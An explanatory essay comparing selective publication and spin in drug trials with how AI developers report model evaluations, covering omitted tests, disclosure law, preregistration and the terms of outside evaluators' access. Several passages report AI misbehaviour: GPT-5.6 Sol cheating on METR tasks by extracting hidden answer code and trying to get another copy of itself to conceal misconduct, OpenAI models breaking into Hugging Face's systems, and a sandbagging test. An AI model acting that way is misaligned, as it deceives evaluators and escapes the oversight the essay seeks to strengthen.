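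Adda and colleagues measured this selective continuation by matching phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result, and used that to predict how many phase III results should be significant. For the ten largest companies, the share of significant results rose by 21.9 percentage points from phase II to phase III, and selective continuation explained all but 3.4 points of that rise. For smaller companies, the share rose by 25.8 points, and selective continuation left 18.4 of those points unexplained.

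Small companies often went on to phase III after weak phase II results, so they should have had more phase III failures than they reported. The number of their phase III results also jumps at the threshold for statistical significance, which Adda and colleagues take as a sign that some companies concealed results that fell short. They suggest that small companies have more to gain from a success than large ones and less reputation to lose.

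The prediction assumes that drugs will do as well in phase III as they did in phase II, on average. Drugs that were lucky in phase II should do worse, which would leave more of the jump unexplained. Larger trials make a real effect easier to detect, which would leave less of it unexplained. The finding for large companies is therefore reassuring but not conclusive. It also does not account for Oostrom's result, since dropping weak drugs cannot explain why Effexor beat Prozac mainly when Wyeth paid.

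### How registration and compulsory reporting work

To register a trial, the sponsor enters it in a public registry before it begins, along with the outcomes it plans to measure. Outsiders can then see if the results never appear, or if an article highlights an outcome that was not in the plan.

Medical journals were the first to put real pressure on sponsors to register trials. In 2004, editors of leading journals announced that they would publish a trial starting in July 2005 or later only if its sponsor had registered it before enrolling patients. According to Turner and colleagues, registrations rose by 73% within five months.

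A 2007 US law then required sponsors of many trials to register them and report the results. According to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*, a sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must also post a summary of the results within 12 months of the primary completion date, when the trial finishes collecting data on its main outcome. The results go into the registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, so a sponsor can no longer cite a journal's lack of interest as a reason for not reporting them.

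*The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies in July 2024 and that the law did not cover most of them. The law excludes, for example, phase I drug trials and studies that only observe patients.

Several findings suggest that the new rules helped. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. It was close to zero among registered trials, but only 12% of the sample was registered, and the difference from unregistered trials could be due to chance. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compared trials of neuropsychiatric drugs before and after the 2007 law. Before the law, 17 of 29 trials without a positive result were either left unpublished or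 published with a misleading interpretation, compared with 1 of 6 afterwards.

These comparisons cannot show which change improved reporting. Lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants were pushing companies towards openness in the same years, and Turner and colleagues accept that reporting might have improved without new rules. They also point out that the neuropsychiatric study looked only at "pivotal" trials, a label often given after a trial has succeeded. That may be why the study found so few failures after 2007.

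### Who obeys the reporting law

Full enforcement of the reporting duty became possible only in 2018, after regulators had spelled out the details. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, then checked every trial that was due to report. Of 4,209 trials, 1,722 (40.9%) had reported on time and another 964 had reported late, for a total of 63.8%. Compliance had not improved since July 2018, and DeVito and colleagues thought a lack of enforcement was the likely reason.

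Companies reported results more often than sponsors with less money at stake. Fierce Biotech's *More than half clinical trials still hidden from public view* gives reporting rates of 50% for industry, 34% for sponsors outside industry and government, and 31% for the US government. Organizations that ran many trials also complied far more often than those that ran few. This suggests that many results are missing because nobody at a university or a small firm had the job of submitting them. Such neglect leaves gaps in the record but doesn't necessarily bias it towards successful trials, as selective withholding does.

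More recent figures are only slightly better. An FDA analysis found that 29.6% of the trials covered by the law had no results in the registry, according to Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026). DeVito and colleagues found 36.2%, but the two counts may not cover comparable trials. On March 30, 2026, the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. According to TranspariMED, which campaigns for full reporting, most of the institutions had never heard from the agency about their legal duties before. The FDA said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results.

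The FDA has rarely gone beyond reminders. FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* counted 232 preliminary notices between 2013 and April 2026, and 8 formal notices of noncompliance since 2021. In October 2026 it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

The FDA can impose fines. The law firm McDermott, in *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, puts the maximum at $10,000 for all violations in a single proceeding, and Clinical Leader reports that penalties can reach $10,000 a day. In January 2020, Ben Goldacre said that, as far as the researchers knew, the FDA had never levied a fine. The agency later turned down a petition to start imposing fines but agreed to publish its preliminary notices, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

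Even if the FDA collected the maximum fine of $10,000 a day, failing to report a trial's results for a year would cost $3.65 million. Oostrom cites an average cost of $35 million for a late-stage trial, so a company with a valuable drug to protect could treat the fine as a modest extra expense. The fine would be a serious threat to a university department, and most careless reporting failures seem to occur at universities. Withholding federal grants, which the law also allows, would give universities another strong incentive to report.

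Compliance is much better when the regulator has asked for a particular study. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials* (2026) describes research on studies that companies promised, or the FDA required, when it approved a drug. Companies had completed them for nearly nine out of ten drugs and had published the great majority of the results. The agency knew which study to expect from each company.

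Results posted in a trial registry do not always match the published ones. *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (Talebi, Redberg and Ross, 2020) compared the two for phase III trials that leading journals published in 2016 and early 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the article differed from the registry. Many of these differences may be trivial, but without the registry nobody outside the company could have found them. A registry helps only if someone makes the comparison, however, and many journals that promised to require registration still publish trials whose sponsors registered them late or not at all.

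Turner and colleagues favor a stronger remedy, the Registered Report. A journal reviews a study's plan and decides whether to publish the study before anyone knows the results, so neither the sponsor nor the editor can base their decision on them. By late 2021 more than 300 journals offered this format, but few major medical journals had adopted it.

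## What AI developers' test reports leave out

Turner and colleagues could count the missing antidepressant trials because the FDA had files on all 74 trials, published or not. Outsiders seldom have a comparable list of the tests a developer ran on an AI model. A benchmark result that the developer never mentions leaves no public trace, so they can't work out what share of the results went unpublished. Instead, researchers have mostly had to measure how much developers disclose about the tests they do report.

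A model report usually gives scores on useful abilities such as programming, results of tests for forbidden content and dangerous capabilities, and the developer's conclusion about the risks. The tests change from one report to the next. For its 2026 report on GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used a harder set of forbidden-content tests, which it had introduced because the older set no longer showed much difference between models. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned that scores from earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because its tests and graders change over time. It is sensible to retire a test that has become too easy, but if a developer drops one without explanation, readers can't tell whether the test was too easy or the new model did badly on it.

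### Three kinds of omission

A developer may never have run a test, may have run it and withheld the result, or may have published the result without describing the method well enough for anyone to interpret it. Each of these omissions should affect a careful reader differently.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could seriously help someone build a biological weapon. A good test would detect that ability 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the developer reports that this test found nothing and describes the method, the reader should lower the estimate to about 5%. If the developer leaves out the method, the reader can't rule out a weak test that would detect the ability only 20% of the time. A reader who considers the two tests equally likely should lower the estimate only to about 11%.

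If there is no result because nobody ran the test, the reader has learned nothing and should stay at 20%. A missing result is more worrying if the developer may have run the test. If the reader thinks the developer was as likely to have run it as not, and expects the developer to publish a clean result and hide a bad one, the probability rises to 31%.

| What the reader knows | Chance that the model has the dangerous ability |
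|---|---|
| Clean result, method described | 5% |
| Clean result, method not described | 11% |
| No result, because nobody ran the test | 20% |
| No result, but the developer may have run the test | 31% |

Many readers probably treat a missing result as a clean one. In this example, they would believe 5% when they should believe 20% or 31%. The 31% figure can be unfair to a developer that kept quiet for a good reason. A developer that avoids a test because it expects a bad result belongs nearer the fourth row than the third, even though it has no result to hide.

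### How much developers disclose about their methods

Missing methods are the easiest omission to measure, because anyone can check which methods a report describes. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies and elsewhere. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, the questions and grading, the elicitation, the model's performance, a comparison such as human experts' scores, and the developer's interpretation. A report gets one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. For full marks on one criterion, a developer must give the scores that would indicate a dangerous ability or rule one out, and disclose whether it set them before or after running the test.

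In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard, which all three had helped write, to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published these reports between April and June 2025. Two of the researchers independently scored most of the tests, all three settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

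The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risks. No test in the Claude 4 report met more than 11 of 23, and none in the Gemini report met more than 5 of 19. The developers could have improved a great deal by copying one another, because 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison were partly or fully met by at least one report. No report met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the specific evidence that would have changed the developer's conclusion about risk.

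Some of the gaps affected what a reader would conclude. The Gemini report compared the new model only with earlier Gemini models, which it somewhat outperformed. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (On a virology test the humans had taken a harder version, so that comparison flatters the model.)

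OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the same virology test. It used a format in which each question has a single correct answer. SecureBio, which made the test, later recommended a harder format in which the model must find every correct answer, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation. But a reader who saw only the two 59% scores could easily have concluded that o3 was no more capable than o1, when the scores matched because the test had reached its ceiling.

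These three companies were among the most open at the time, so the industry as a whole would probably have scored lower. The scores are also more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. Nobody appears to have published STREAM scores for 2026 reports. The closest later study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and checked whether each came with the basic settings needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring measure. On 180 pairings of a model and a benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, outsiders supplied 16.6% of the settings on average and developers supplied none.

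The collection draws heavily on leaderboards and shared databases, so it may miss settings that a developer described elsewhere. It is therefore stronger evidence of gaps in the public record than of developers hiding their settings. Readers also have few ways to check a score, since only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the pairings. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases.

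Testers can describe their method in a few sentences. SecureBio did so for its April 2026 test of GPT-5.5, disclosing that it had tested two pre-release versions, had access to them from April 2 to April 9, and worked with the filters for biological content switched off. Readers can tell from this that the filters did not lower the scores and that the testers had only a week.

### Unpublished results and missing reports

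The STREAM standard applies only to tests that appear in a developer's report, so a developer could earn full marks while leaving out every test that went badly. A company that publishes no report gets no score. Reed and colleagues noted that some companies had released no report for their flagship models in spring 2025, and others had written too little about chemical and biological tests for a useful comparison.

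Public reporting was largely voluntary in 2023 and 2024, when 16 companies each made eight commitments to the White House, including to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on what they had disclosed about all eight by the end of 2024. The average was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies could have kept some commitments, such as protecting their models from theft, without publishing any evidence, but they could keep the reporting commitment only by publishing. The White House had set up no way to check whether they did.

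Developers do sometimes publish unwelcome results. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports a study with nearly 800 participants that Amazon worked on with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The study found that the model helped people with the scientific and technical side of planning a radiological attack, and Amazon added safeguards. But the study also put the model below Amazon's overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so publishing the finding was a weaker test of Amazon's openness than publishing one that would have delayed the release.

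Developers generally publish reports when they release a model, so the public may learn nothing about tests of a model that stays inside the company. Such a model can still do harm, as the OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. A developer that abandons a model after poor results also has no release to prompt a report, though those results may be the most useful ones for other developers and regulators.

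### Good reasons to keep details private

Developers have three good reasons to withhold some information. Publishing a model's full answer to a question about enhancing a virus could help someone do it. Published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory. And a company's methods for eliciting its models' capabilities may be commercially valuable, or may help attackers use those capabilities.

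None of these reasons requires developers to withhold everything. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. A report that does this loses no marks. They also suggest printing an example question with the dangerous parts removed. Reed and colleagues point out that publishing one question is far less likely to contaminate training data than publishing the whole test.

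Kalkar and colleagues propose more tiers of disclosure for evaluations by independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI. The company and the body overseeing the IVOs would receive everything. A business that uses the model would receive the findings relevant to its own system, without the developer's trade secrets. Standards bodies and policy makers would receive anonymized findings combined from many evaluations, and the public would receive a statement of what the IVO assessed, the overall result and its limits.

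A weakness of tiered disclosure is that an outside body can vouch only for the material it receives. If a developer shares the sensitive details of four tests and never mentions a fifth, the body can report accurately on the four without knowing the fifth exists. The good reasons for withholding a test's details apply much less to the fact that it was run. Disclosing how many tests were run, and how many of them went unpublished, would rarely help anyone build a weapon. A full list might reveal something about a company's plans, but a regulator could hold the list and publish only the counts.

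### What the law requires developers to publish

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish certain information by the time they release a new frontier model. They must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may remove trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security or public safety, but must then describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

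SB 53 does not require developers to list all the tests they ran. The duty to report results covers catastrophic risk, so a developer can still run four programming benchmarks and publish one. Even for dangerous capabilities, the law covers the assessments that developers carry out under their own safety frameworks, which can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. These criteria are demanding for a young industry, and companies may do more than their frameworks promise. But if a developer's framework promises little testing, the law requires it to summarize few results.

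California's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer fails to publish a required document or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The state might be able to penalize a developer that summarized its reassuring results and hid an alarming one, although the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

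Models used inside a company fall under a separate rule. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers removed these assessments from the public reporting requirement and made the summaries confidential. The state may therefore learn of a dangerous internal model from these filings, but the public will not.

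Developers of the most advanced AI models can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code requires a participating developer to give the EU's AI Office a report with all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The report must also describe how the developer ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities. The developer must deliver it by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except any that national security law requires. A developer acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version first.

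The developer must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so it can't pick only reassuring ones. But if 10% of a model's answers were dangerous, five random examples would include a dangerous one only 41% of the time, though the office can ask for more.

These rules come much closer than California's to requiring a complete list of tests, but the developer still judges which results are relevant, and the rules mostly don't cover commercial benchmarks. The public gets less information than the AI Office, because developers have to publish a summary only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out commercially sensitive information. The code also keeps developers' submissions under the AI Act's confidentiality rules, so outside researchers can't easily check the public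 summaries against them, as Turner and colleagues checked journal articles against the FDA's files.

### Recording a test plan in advance

Drug companies must register many trials in advance. The closest equivalent in AI is a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues from November 2026. Before testing starts, an IVO would record the question it wants to answer, the version of the system, the intended use, its methods and the evidence it needs to reach a conclusion. It would document and justify any later changes, and its report would separate the results of planned tests from anything it found by exploring further. If the company withheld necessary information, the IVO could report that the evidence was insufficient, so the company could not pass by withholding it.

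This plan is the outside evaluator's and doesn't cover the developer's own tests. For those, Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publicly record in advance what evidence would signal a higher level of risk, while remaining free to revise it. Some developers already do part of this. OpenAI sets thresholds for such evidence internally, and Anthropic has published thresholds for individual tests. Registering a whole test plan seems to be very rare. Reuel, Chim and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a preregistered plan, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks, though the field is new and few people would have had a reason to fill it in.

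Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from the first section, had recorded a plan to run four programming benchmarks, with one attempt per problem and no tools. Anyone could have seen that three results were missing and that the published score came from five attempts per problem. If the plan had also set the threshold for extra safeguards at 20 break-ins out of 100, the developer could not have quietly raised it to 40 after the model scored 35.

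But the developer could run all the tests privately before recording anything. It would learn that the rival was ahead on three of the benchmarks and record a plan that named only the fourth. It would also learn that Heron managed 12 break-ins under weak conditions and 35 under strong ones, and specify the weak conditions in the plan. It could then follow its plan exactly and publish every result. Readers would be worse off than if there had been no plan, because they would trust the results more.

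A recorded plan would still remove some of the luck. Suppose two models are equally good, and the developer of one privately runs ten benchmarks and picks three that its model happened to win. If the developer has to repeat those three with fresh questions, its model will win all of them only one time in eight. Repeating them with the same questions removes much less of the luck, because some of it came from which questions were on the benchmarks. Fresh questions don't solve the problem with the break-in test, because conditions that held Heron to 12 the first time will probably hold it to about 12 again.

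AI developers can secretly try out a test before recording a plan for it much more easily than drug companies can, but partial remedies exist. One would be to record the plan before the model finishes training, when the developer can test only unfinished versions. Another is for an outside evaluator to choose the test conditions and keep the questions secret until the test. The evaluator may have to reveal part of its plan to get access, which gives the developer time to prepare. But because the plan specifies the model version, the developer could not substitute an altered model without a recorded change to the plan.

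The most direct remedy would be to require developers to declare every earlier run of the same test on any version of the model, with the conditions and score of each. Readers would then know how many results the developer had to choose from. A developer that left runs out would be making a false statement, which anyone with access to its computing logs could expose.

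## How results are described

A company can run a fair test, publish every number and still mislead readers by how it describes the results. Medical researchers use the term "spin" for wording that makes a result seem better than the data support. A careful reader can often catch spin because the article includes the disappointing number, but can't check a trial that a company withholds. Many readers, though, form their view from an article's abstract or the chart at the top of an announcement.

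### Spin in medical journals

Spin is easiest to identify when a trial's main outcome was not statistically significant, because there is no clear success to report. In *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), Isabelle Boutron and colleagues reviewed 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and found 72 of this type. They counted as spin anything that stressed the treatment's benefits or distracted readers from the main result, whatever the writer's motive. In 42 reports (58%), the abstract's conclusion contained spin, and 17 of those conclusions mentioned only the treatment's effectiveness. Thirteen reports had spin in their titles.

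*Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* found spin at a similar rate, in 48% of abstract conclusions from 93 heart trials. Thirteen abstracts emphasized a statistically significant secondary outcome, and ten emphasized a subgroup of patients. Eight emphasized how much patients had improved since the start of the trial, which can make almost any treatment look good because patients on placebo often improve too.

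A non-significant result doesn't prove that a treatment is useless, because the trial may have been too small to detect a benefit. An accurate conclusion would be that the trial did not show a benefit. These counts also include trials without a commercial sponsor, so they partly reflect researchers' general wish for favorable results. Sponsors probably add to this bias, since Cochrane found that conclusions match results less often in sponsored studies.

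Registration puts a trial's main outcome on record, but the article's writers still choose the wording, so it may reduce spin only a little. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examined acupuncture trials with non-significant main outcomes and found spin in the abstract conclusions of 13 of the 27 trials registered in advance and 17 of the 26 unregistered ones. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

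### Whether spin changes readers' judgment

In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014), Boutron's team tested whether spin affects how clinicians interpret trial results. They took abstracts of cancer trials that had a non-significant main outcome and a spun conclusion, and rewrote them without the spin. They then randomly assigned 300 clinicians to read one version or the other and rate how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

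The difference of 0.71 points is modest, and its confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 1.35, so the true effect could be negligible or nearly twice as large. The clinicians were also unusually expert, since the researchers had recruited people who had written trial reports, served as trial investigators or reviewed grant applications. They seem to have noticed a problem with the trials with spun abstracts, because they rated them as less rigorous, but they still rated the treatments as more beneficial.

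Patients may be easier to sway than clinicians. Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) ran similar experiments in which patients and caregivers read news stories about drug studies, reported in *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*. Spin raised their ratings of the treatments by 1.7 to 2.3 points, or roughly 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations, compared with about a quarter of a standard deviation for the clinicians. The comparison is rough because the clinicians read abstracts rather than news stories. The experiments measured readers' opinions but did not track what they did afterwards.

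### Study 329

The drug company SmithKline Beecham, later part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), sponsored Study 329 in the 1990s to test whether its antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) helped teenagers. The trial randomly assigned 275 patients aged 12 to 18 to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older drug imipramine, or placebo. The protocol, the plan written beforehand, named two main outcomes based on the Hamilton scale, on which a higher score means worse depression. The first was the average fall in patients' scores, and the second was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The protocol also named six secondary outcomes.

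A 2001 journal article concluded that paroxetine was "generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents". But *Clinical Trials and Drug Promotion* (Jureidini, McHenry and Mansfield, 2008) showed from company documents released in litigation that the drug had failed on all eight planned outcomes.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) explains how the article could present the trial as a success. The article reported eight outcomes, and the only significant ones were the four that were not in the protocol. According to the company's internal report, those four came from an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. If so, nobody could have chosen them based on the results. But Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and received none.

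The same internal report compared paroxetine with placebo on 28 outcomes, each analyzed in two ways, for a total of 56 comparisons. If the drug did nothing, about three of those would be significant by chance on average, though some might favor the placebo. To guard against this, the protocol required a test for any difference among the three groups, and allowed comparisons between pairs of groups only if that test was significant. The article reported only the comparisons between pairs.

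Le Noury and colleagues reanalyzed the original data according to the protocol. Depression scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine, 9.0 with imipramine and 9.1 with placebo. Differences this large would arise by chance about one time in five if the treatments worked equally well. Scores fell 1.6 points more with paroxetine than with placebo, but the protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients. The reanalysis also found more suicidal thoughts and behavior among patients on paroxetine.

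The finding on benefit is firmer than the one on harms because the researchers followed the company's own plan to reach it. To count harms, they had to reclassify some events, such as ones recorded as "mood lability" that they judged to be suicidal. They used original case forms for only 34% of the patients, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)*. Some of them had previously criticized the study, and they acknowledge that readers might suspect bias.

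GSK maintained that the article reflected its authors' "honestly-held views". That may be true, but sincere authors can write misleading conclusions. In 2012 the company agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges including promoting Paxil for teenagers and helping to publish a misleading article. The journal first attached a warning to the article in 2025. In March 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit seeking a retraction because the plaintiff lacked standing, according to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026), and the journal's review was still unfinished.

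### Comparisons in AI announcements

AI developers often present their main conclusion as a chart or table of scores. When Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it gave the model's score on the general knowledge test MMLU as 90.0%, next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Gemini had worked through each question 32 times and usually gave its most common answer, while GPT-4 had answered once, after seeing five sample questions. Google's technical report scored both models under both methods, and GPT-4 led by 86.4% to 83.7% with single answers, while Gemini led by 90.0% to 87.3% with 32 attempts. Either comparison would have been fair, but the announcement compared Gemini's higher score with GPT-4's lower one.

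A rival's model can look weak if only the developer's own model gets a harness that suits it, as in the comparison of Astra with Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3.

Developers can also report a quantity that is easily mistaken for a more demanding one. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could work continuously for 30 hours, and commenters on *tdko's shortform*, a forum thread, compared this with METR's estimate of 113 minutes for the same model. The figures don't conflict, because METR's measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take a human expert, while Anthropic's is how long the model kept running. One commenter objected that any model could work for 30 hours if someone slowed it down enough. Readers can't tell how impressive the 30 hours are without knowing the tasks and the success rate.

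An independent rerun can show that a developer's score is hard to reproduce, but it can't show by itself that the developer described the score misleadingly. Different prompts, budgets and model versions can produce gaps like those Reuel, Chim and colleagues found between organizations' scores, even if nobody favors a model. These differences may also explain much of the gap between the two o3 scores on FrontierMath. Bias would be more likely if developers consistently reported higher scores than outsiders did for their own models and lower scores for rivals' models. The clearest way to see the effect of a reporting choice is to count the same test runs in different ways.

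### One scoring decision, two different headlines

METR estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours when it counted successes from exploiting the test, and about 6 hours when it didn't.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organization arrives at these numbers. It gives a model more than a hundred software tasks, with six runs at each, and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a human expert needs. In simplified form:

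chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 13-hour horizon would succeed at an 8-hour task 62% of the time, and one with a 6-hour horizon would succeed 43% of the time. Reclassifying about one in five runs on long tasks as failures could therefore halve the reported time horizon.

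The decision also changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of roughly 11 hours, judging by Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so GPT-5.4 is either slightly ahead or far behind. A chart that used the 13-hour figure for GPT-5.4 would be fair only if it also counted any successes Opus 4.6 achieved by exploiting the test.

METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

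| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

A developer could quote the last figure to customers and the first to a regulator, and both would come from the same runs. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so it is not a neutral compromise.

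METR nevertheless concluded that Sol did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR disclosed this reasoning, and the conclusion may well be right. But METR reached it after the planned measurement had failed and did not say what result would have led to the opposite conclusion. In Study 329, by contrast, the protocol specified 4 points in advance, so anyone can see that 1.6 was not enough.

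### When a test finds no danger

In dangerous-capability tests, spin usually means treating a failure to find danger as proof of safety. Suppose a model fails in all 20 attempts to break into a network. A model with a true success rate of 14% would still do this about 5% of the time. The developer can accurately report that the model did not succeed in 20 attempts under the stated conditions, but these results don't support the claim that the model cannot break into networks.

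Tests of whether a model misbehaves need the same care. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It indicated to the model that high scores might block its release or cause developers to remove some of its abilities. The model still answered almost every question correctly. However, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the comparison samples. OpenAI reports both findings and warns against reading too much into the good behavior. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.5 did not underperform in a test it often seemed to recognize, but it does not establish how the model would behave if it suspected nothing.

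METR found some reassurance even in Sol's bad behavior, which included attempts to make another copy of the model conceal evidence of misconduct. OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents and the company had told METR about them, so METR reasoned that the monitoring would probably catch worse tendencies too. This is some evidence that the monitoring works, but little evidence that it would catch a model that hides its misbehavior well. METR acknowledges this limit and says it would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible problems, since that model might have learned to evade detection. It says an ordinary test before release can't determine whether a model has done so.

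### Matching each claim to its evidence

OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators proposes a remedy. It divides claims about AI systems into three types and specifies the set-up that each requires.

| Claim | Set-up it requires |
|---|---|
| Capability: the system can do tasks of a certain kind | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| Comparison: system A outperforms system B | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a standard set of harnesses chosen in advance |
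| Safeguards: the protections withstand attack | The strongest credible attack by the relevant kind of attacker, within a stated budget |

These rules would prevent several of the misleading descriptions above. A developer could not present a low hacking score from a weak harness as the limit of a model's ability. A claim about 30 hours of work would need details of the tasks, tools and budget. The guidance also asks evaluators to check for exploited flaws, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and sandbagging, and to explain how confirmed cases affected the score. An evaluator who followed it could not report the 13-hour figure for GPT-5.4 without also mentioning the 6-hour one.

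The guidance would do less about conclusions drawn after the fact. Evaluators who follow it would state the claim a test is meant to support, but they wouldn't have to decide in advance which result would count against that claim. The guidance doesn't cover claims about misalignment, such as METR's reassurance about Sol. Because OpenAI wrote it for outside evaluators' reports, developers can ignore it in their own announcements.

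Labels may also be less effective than the guidance assumes. OpenAI would allow a chart that shows each model in its own best set-up, provided the label makes clear that it compares whole systems. But Google had already labeled the two methods in its Gemini table, and a hurried reader would still have compared 90.0% with 86.4%. Even a reader who notices the label may not discount the lead enough, since clinicians in the 2014 experiment who doubted a trial's rigor still viewed its treatment more favorably. If the main chart showed both models' scores under the same method, readers would not have to make that correction themselves.

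## The terms on which outside evaluators get access

Suppose the developer of Heron, the invented model from earlier sections, invites an outside evaluator to repeat its break-in test. The developer offers only the version that refuses most hacking requests, allows five days and reserves the right to approve the report. The evaluator works honestly and gets the same result as the developer, 12 successes in 100. The evaluator never sees the version without refusals, which scores 35 with tools and several attempts. Readers will trust the low score more because an independent body has confirmed it, although it is as misleading as before.

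Real agreements are seldom this one-sided, and most of their terms have some justification. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the terms at eight developers in November 2025. It found no mention of outside evaluators for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The other five developers' terms were as follows.

| Developer and model | Deepest access for an outside evaluator | Longest continuous access | Who could publish |
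|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early version, before release | Not given | Evaluator, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | "Helpful-only" version, no filters | Two to three weeks | Evaluator, but only with OpenAI's approval for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Preview version, filters off | Three to five weeks | Google DeepMind, whose own staff wrote the reports |
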